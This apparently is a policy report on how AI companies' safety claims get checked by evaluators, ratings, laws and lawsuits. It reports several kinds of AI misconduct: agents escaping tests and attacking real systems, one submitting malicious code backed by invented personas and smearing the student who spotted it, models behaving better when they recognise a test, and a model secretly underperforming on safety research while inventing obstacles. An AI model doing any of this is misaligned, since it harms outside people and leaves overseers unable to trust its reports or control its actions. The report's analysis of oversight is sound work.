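Preparing for an outside investigation can lead a company to find incidents that its own search missed. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

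Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most worried about, had disregarded strong evidence that the internet connection was real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

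The July account was therefore incomplete and partly wrong. Nothing in the September report suggests that Anthropic knew this in July, and it corrected the errors publicly within six weeks. But no outsider could have corrected them, because only Anthropic had the transcripts.

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate these incidents is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. But interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that involved contact with METR, may have made some people in the industry more cautious.

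### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI, by contrast, had evidence before the developer did. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which it was testing the hacking abilities of seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it.

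Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent responded by trying to discredit him from a fake account, so he must have recognised the danger before AISI shut the test down. He did not know that the code came from an AI safety test.

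AISI shared some of the blame. As was its normal practice, it had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable unless it went outside it. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the tests, and its general security system raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began. It has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, iTnews reported. Because AISI was investigating its own failure as well as Anthropic's model, it planned to have METR review the incident.

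Anthropic first responded in August by calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It then analysed the transcripts. Anthropic and AISI published separate studies on 23 October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid arguments for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

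Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agreed that Mythos 5 had acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarised the assessment's verdict on the model as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic could have blamed AISI's configuration, but instead accepted that its model was at fault.

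In this case, AISI, an outside evaluator, found the bad behavior and Anthropic confirmed it. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. AISI found out partly by luck, since it had set out to measure hacking ability rather than deception.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, AI models can recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. For a random pair with one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models have probably improved. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The card described more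 signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested.

A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2.8%. If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure 1.45%. The company could then truthfully report that measured misbehaviour had fallen by almost half, although behaviour in real use had not changed.

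This ambiguity affected the October studies. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree over how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

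Anthropic had run into the same difficulty in September. In its simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would have done on the real internet.

Evaluators can still learn from a model's bad behaviour. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while attacking real people, so a model's belief that it is being tested is a poor reason to discount what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, particularly if the model appears to know that someone is watching. A developer's claim that a model is dangerous is therefore easier to verify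 than a claim that it is safe.

### Bad news that only the company can see

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when asked to help with safety research. They gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about some of the tasks, but the model did not tell anyone it was holding back.

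OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this behaviour. An outsider with access to GPT-6 Astra could repeat the comparison now that OpenAI has described it, but would have had little reason to try it before. OpenAI's researchers found the problem because they used the model for safety research every day. Similarly, the engineer at Northeast Utilities uncovered misconduct while doing his ordinary job.

A company that discloses problems in its models gives critics material that a quieter competitor withholds. The number of problems a developer reports depends on how many its models have, how hard it looks and how much it chooses to publish, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each factor contributes. Zero reported incidents could mean that a company's models are safe or that nobody searched the transcripts. Anthropic's first search was honest but too narrow, and it missed a break-in.

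Laws requiring every developer to report certain incidents would make the numbers easier to compare. But these laws would not reveal problems that a developer has missed, so evaluators also need access to internal models and records.

### Safety ratings

Several organisations publish ratings that compare developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, produces the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to companies. Eight outside experts graded each developer in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

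Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities.

The grades are expert judgements about what companies disclose. The panel did not inspect internal models or check whether developers kept to their published rules. A company could therefore score well for a detailed safety framework that its staff ignored, or score badly because it published little about its good private practices. The experts' own views about risk also affect the grades, especially for plans to control systems that do not exist yet.

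Ratings of this kind can still expose a broken promise, for example if a company stops publishing system cards after committing to them. They also pressure companies to disclose more. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, so ratings alone evidently do not keep companies open.

The safety grades would be more useful if graders marked each piece of evidence as an unsupported statement by the company, a statement with published data, or a finding that an outsider had confirmed. Readers could then see how much of a C+ rested on the company's word.

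### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

Developers can currently decide whether to admit evaluators, and on what terms. Freedman and Gillian Hadfield supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill to license independent verifiers. The bill draws on an idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government decides what results it wants, licenses private organisations to achieve them, and requires companies to hire one of them. The government supervises these organisations and can revoke their licences.

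Supporters argue that private verifiers could pay specialists more than a government agency can, and could update their methods as quickly as the models change. Licensing could also protect verifiers from the pressure that METR described. If the law guaranteed access, a verifier could publish a critical report without risking its next invitation. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because carelessly approving a dangerous developer could put them out of business.

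One objection is that regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. The risk is high when both draw on the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues note that many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Barring them all might leave too few qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues would let them contribute to parts of an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead one.

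Companies might also shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe company, and their errors are independent. An unsafe company that must accept the first decision wins approval 20% of the time. One that can try all five and keep the refusals secret wins approval 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Verifiers would learn that strictness loses customers. A law could prevent this by having the government assign verifiers, or at least by making companies report every refusal and every change of verifier.

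Companies are more tempted to shop for a lenient auditor if approval brings legal protection. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

The lack of agreed standards is probably the most serious objection for now. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are universally accepted, and that none are detailed enough. A verifier can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own release rules. Judging whether those tests were adequate is much harder, and a company with a vague framework would be easier to approve than one with precise commitments. If Congress requires verification before standards exist, verifiers may only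 confirm that a company's paperwork is in order.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because auditors develop standards partly by doing audits, and developers are releasing more capable models in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting at level 1 for frontier AI in general, moving the most advanced developers to level 2 soon, and creating a supervisory body like the one that has inspected American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Each published opinion would state its level. Buyers who saw a level 1 certificate would then know that the verifier had found no glaring problem but had not tried to find out whether the company was lying.

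## What can regulators demand of AI companies, and have they used their powers?

Regulators can demand more than outside evaluators can, because a company that ignores a subpoena may end up in court. But under the American laws written for frontier AI, the state mostly receives reports that companies write about themselves. Older laws against deceiving consumers give officials more power to investigate, and most public enforcement against AI companies has relied on these laws.

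| Law | What companies must provide | Can the regulator check it? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Only if the attorney general investigates | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Mostly receives reports | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
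| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Technical documents; for the most capable models, also risk assessments and incident reports | Yes, by demanding information and testing models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| State consumer protection laws | Nothing routinely | Yes, by subpoena | Varies; $2,500 per violation in California's suit against OpenAI | In force for decades |

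### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

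They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that the report must give the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played. The company does not have to use outside evaluators. A system card that contains the same information is enough, so developers that already published detailed cards had little to add.

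SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

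SB 53's ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that published a wrong test result through an honest and reasonable mistake would not violate it. If the same mistake appeared in a registration statement and mattered to investors, the company would be liable to them.

Under *California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026), a large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and outsiders can sometimes check compliance by comparing the framework with a system card. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for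 long periods, and that it had complied with the law. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide who was right.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could dispute whether a particular incident meets those conditions.

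Legislators had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives the state some information about models that the public cannot test. But SB 53 does not give the office a right to inspect those models or repeat the assessments. If a summary left out an alarming result, the office would probably have no way to tell. The attorney general could demand the full assessment under separate investigative powers, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing, a difficulty the FAA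 also had with Boeing's simulator test.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive information from developers and publish an annual report. The state attorney general will be able to sue companies that fail to report or make false statements. As in California, lawmakers reduced the penalties. The version they first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

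The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much stronger powers to check what it receives. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation on them, except for some freely available models. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

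The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the kind of connection customers use, or through other means, including source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

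These powers would let the AI Office rerun a test and compare the result with the company's report. But the rules focus on models on the European market, so it is less certain how far they apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Office also needs staff who can run difficult tests on the newest models.

Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. It must still show in another way that it complies with the act, and its refusal is not evidence of misrepresentation.

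### Laws against deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can investigate almost any public claim an AI company makes to consumers. They do not need an AI-specific law to do this, and they can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A published safety framework or a pledge to the White House can become evidence in such a case if customers would reasonably have relied on it.

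The FTC has more power to investigate than to punish. It usually cannot seek a fine for a company's first deceptive claim, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main way to recover consumers' money directly in federal court. States can often seek a penalty for each violation, including the first, which is partly why they matter so much in policing AI companies' claims.

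### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to limit what states can do about AI. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the US Senate removed the ban in July 2025. That September, the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its authority to override such laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected in December.

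The same month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides it. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

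In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed a safety pledge with Trump. It committed them to more internal oversight and independent auditing but was not legally binding, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In early October, a presidential task force announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. A court will enforce such an order only if a statute, a contract or other legal authority supports it.

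### Florida and the multistate investigation

On 1 June 2026, Florida filed what its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the first state-led suit against OpenAI. The suit named five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, and sought damages, a court order and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Its ten counts included fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and breaches of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

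Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden serious risks of ChatGPT, suppressed internal warnings and falsely assured users that the product was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated with the police, and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in that shooting and another to seek help.

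In 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI smarter than humans. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. OpenAI's records of chip use could show whether this is true, but the parties would have to agree on how to count, since 20% of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it owned later. Even if OpenAI broke its promise, that would not prove it intended to when it made the promise.

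*Fortune* had already reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Florida's complaint indicates that the state could see little from outside the company. Its lawyers claimed personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and made every other allegation on "information and belief", meaning that they thought it was true but could not vouch for it. This wording is common in lawsuits, and the state could use the case to demand the records it lacked.

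In June, other states began investigating whether ChatGPT had harmed its users. Forty-two attorneys general had joined, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press mentioned only "several states" and received no replies when it asked a dozen attorneys general for details (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The reports could both be accurate, because a few states can issue a subpoena on behalf of a larger group. Stan reported that New York's subpoena sought records on advertising, health data, children and older people, how OpenAI kept users engaged, and its internal policies. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would respond constructively.

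After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 15 attorneys general wrote to it in August. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe. They also asserted that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement described the model as one that OpenAI had "released", although most of the agents ran on an internal research model. That error would matter in a lawsuit, because a company makes different promises about a public product and an internal experiment.

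On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a court to restrain OpenAI while Florida's case continued. His request cited an Axios report from two days earlier that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Another group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

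### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack around the beginning of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. His office had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and on 16 November he sued its nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

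The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and as under the FTC's rule on deception, the state does not have to prove intent. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public and does not require a false statement. SB 53 is not listed on the title page, where lawyers name the main laws they are suing under, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state bring in violations of other laws.

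Bonta alleged that OpenAI misled the public with these assurances:

- It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It used test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, ran them in a flawed environment and did not follow its own policies. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reported a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

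The monitoring claim looks like the strongest of the deception claims. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. But OpenAI could answer that it had described its general practice, that a monitoring system can exist and still fail, or that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false. The exact wording of each statement will therefore be important. It also matters whether OpenAI ignored the warnings or missed them. If it missed them, it might have believed what it told the public, which would weaken a fraud claim but would not defeat a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

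Bonta also alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing ("at least 80" in his press release). The figure came from OpenAI, so it depends on what the company counts as losing control and how thoroughly it looked for such cases. Duball reported that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, but the two figures cannot be compared directly, because one incident can affect several organisations and OpenAI also sent notices about activity that disrupted websites without breaking into them.

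The 80 incidents are the best evidence that a regulator learned something the public did not know, but Bonta complained that he had learned far too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

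According to Barmann, Pusateri also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems. But it does not answer the deception claim, because whether OpenAI misled people about its monitoring depends on what OpenAI told them and what it did.

The case is at an early stage, and no court has tested the state's allegations. *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post on 23 November, still reported only the filing and Bonta's comments on it.

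### The FTC and other developers

The FTC is the only American regulator publicly investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the 2026 safety incidents. A spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was looking into them and other AI companies (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October, it sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material, according to Curi, citing a person familiar with the investigation. An investigator would look for deception by comparing the marketing with the incident records. An investigation alone does not mean that either company deceived anyone.

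The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to third-party AI organisations. If METR was among them, the agency might be able to obtain the private version of METR's report on OpenAI, because a confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from answering a government subpoena. The FTC could then act on the material even if the public never saw it.

Other actions have involved Google, Meta and xAI, mostly over harm to users rather than claims about dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected the children who used them. The FTC issued the orders for a study, which can lead to enforcement, but it did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

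A month earlier, the attorney general of Texas had begun investigating whether Meta and Character.AI, a chatbot company, deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The investigation concerned possible misrepresentation of a consumer product, not of a frontier model's safety.

In January 2026, California began investigating xAI after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The same month, the European Commission began investigating Grok's use on the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms. Condon also mentioned European investigations into antisemitic content from Grok. These cases mainly concern what Grok produced and how well the companies controlled it.

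The federal government has used other powers against Anthropic. According to Condon, in June 2026 the Trump administration directed the company, for national security reasons, to cut off access to two of its models for users abroad. The directive shows that officials can act quickly against a frontier developer, but it did not involve checking any of the company's claims.

Google seems to have faced the least public enforcement over the safety of its AI. That might be because it behaved better, because it disclosed less, or because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. Counting lawsuits is therefore a poor way to compare how honest the companies are.

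As of early December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have fined any frontier developer under the AI Act, but it had held the power to do so for only four months. Under the older law on online platforms, the Commission took two years from opening its first case against X to imposing a fine, €120 million in December 2025, so a fine under the AI Act within four months would have been surprisingly fast.

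### What prompted the regulators to act

The table lists the main actions that attorneys general and the FTC took in 2026 over the safety of frontier companies' AI. Florida appears twice because its September request relied on new information.

| Action in 2026 | Company | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| California investigates Grok images, January | xAI | Visible harm |
| Florida sues, June | OpenAI | Visible harm: a shooting |
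| Several states issue a subpoena, June | OpenAI | Not announced |
| 15 attorneys general write, August | OpenAI | Company disclosure |
| California investigates, then sues, September to November | OpenAI | Company disclosure |
| Florida asks for a court order, September | OpenAI | News report |
| FTC demands documents, October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced |
| Group of attorneys general sues, October | OpenAI | Not announced |

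Five of the eight actions followed visible harm, a disclosure or a news report. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the other three, so at most three began with a regulator's own discovery. Two of those three concerned ChatGPT's users and probably did not begin that way, because families had been suing OpenAI and talking to reporters about suicides since 2025.

The FTC's investigation is the most likely exception. Walker reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. If so, that disclosure cannot have prompted it, but earlier news reports or complaints could have. The FTC also demanded records from OpenAI in 2023, according to press reports at the time, but has apparently not announced any result.

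Labeling the Hugging Face case "company disclosure" also gives OpenAI slightly too much credit, since the victim already knew of the attack and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Still, no regulator seems to have been the first to notice the problem in any of the eight actions. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, the SEC and other regulators exposed about 20% of the frauds that companies had not revealed themselves. Eight actions are too few to compare meaningfully with that figure, and most are still unproven. But they fit the view that regulators usually join a case after someone else has found the problem.

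Regulators were useful at a later stage. Bonta's office asked OpenAI about the other incidents and obtained a total, but not the details. A reporter could not have forced OpenAI to answer those questions, and METR had agreed to examine only one incident.

### Fines and revenue

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, which is about $96 million a day, or $4 million an hour. The table compares this with the penalties the company could face.

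| Penalty | Calculation | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | Legal maximum | $1 million | 15 minutes |
| California's suit, if each of 80 incidents counts once | 80 × 2 defendants × $2,500 | $400,000 | 6 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion | $392 million | 4 days |

Penalties in California could be far higher, because a judge decides what counts as one violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted individual misleading communications as violations. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Judges can set a lower amount, and they consider factors such as how serious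 the misconduct was and how much the company can pay.

The European limit is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a company's growth. OpenAI's limit of $392 million is about 1.1% of the revenue it expects in 2026. Anthropic's limit, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, is about $138 million, or 0.4% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

These differences affect whether lying would be profitable. Suppose a company could earn an extra $140 million by misstating a test result to release a model two weeks early. A $1 million fine would leave it $139 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. A $392 million fine would make the lie unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught were above 36%.

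Besides fines, California wants a court order against unsafe testing and wants OpenAI to give up the money it gained from the alleged misconduct. An order that delayed a new model by a month could cost OpenAI more than the European fine. A company preparing to sell shares must tell buyers about serious lawsuits and investigations, which may lower the price they will pay.

### Confidential cases, new laws and politics

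Regulators may have achieved more than the public record shows. They normally keep investigations confidential, partly to protect companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. An official who persuaded a company to withdraw a false claim might never disclose it publicly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary no earlier than January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, let alone whether it questioned any of them.

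The newest laws have also had little time to work. SB 53 is less than a year old, so the lack of penalties under it or the AI Act does not show that they have failed. California sued about ten weeks after the investigation that led to the suit was announced, which is fast for a case this complicated. But regulators already had bans on deceptive business practices, which are decades old, and OpenAI had been making public claims about safety for years before Florida sued.

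A harder problem is that officials may choose their targets for political reasons, a risk that Anthropic named in its S-1. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain after it refused to let the US military use its models without certain limits. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that decision, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April, an appeals court declined to suspend a parallel decision while it considered the case.

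Investigators may also have prejudged the industry. According to Walker, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Ferguson also co-chairs the presidential task force on AI. A company under investigation could reasonably worry about bias, although his remark doesn't affect whether its safety claims were true.

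The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were all Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, but they objected to much the same conduct, so party loyalty does not explain the state cases well. Most state attorneys general are elected, though, and suing a famous company attracts attention whichever party they belong to. That gives them a reason to pursue cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT before they examine a less familiar developer's claims about a model the public has never used.

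Political influence can protect companies as well. Duball, citing Semafor, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early draft of the safety pledge before AI executives met Trump. This does not show that Meta received special treatment, since companies often advise on rules for their industry. But a regulator who answers to the president may find it harder to act against a company that helped write the president's policy.

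## Who checks promises about how AI companies are governed?

OpenAI promised that a nonprofit would control it, and Anthropic promised that an independent trust would choose most of its directors. These promises are harder to check than claims about monitoring, which a regulator can compare with incident records, because evidence about who really controls a company often appears only when its leaders come into conflict.

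Who can enforce a promise depends on where the company made it.

| Where the promise appears | Example | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's legal purpose | OpenAI's nonprofit must benefit all of humanity | State attorneys general | The charity's board, within limits set by charity law |
| A company's charter | Anthropic's trust elects most directors | The trust and other shareholders | Usually the board and shareholders together |
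| An agreement with a state | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | California's attorney general | Both sides together |
| A safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | California's attorney general, since January 2026 | The company |
| A public pledge | OpenAI's offer of computing power to a safety team | Usually nobody, unless the pledge was deceptive | The company |

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but this status gives the public little power over them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose against profit. At a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Judges also defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no conflict of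 interest.

A company can drop its status as a public benefit corporation without many people noticing. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, which registered as one in Nevada in 2023, had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. The change was in state records, but a lawyer for xAI's founder, Elon Musk, still called the company a public benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

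### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge of both. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples.

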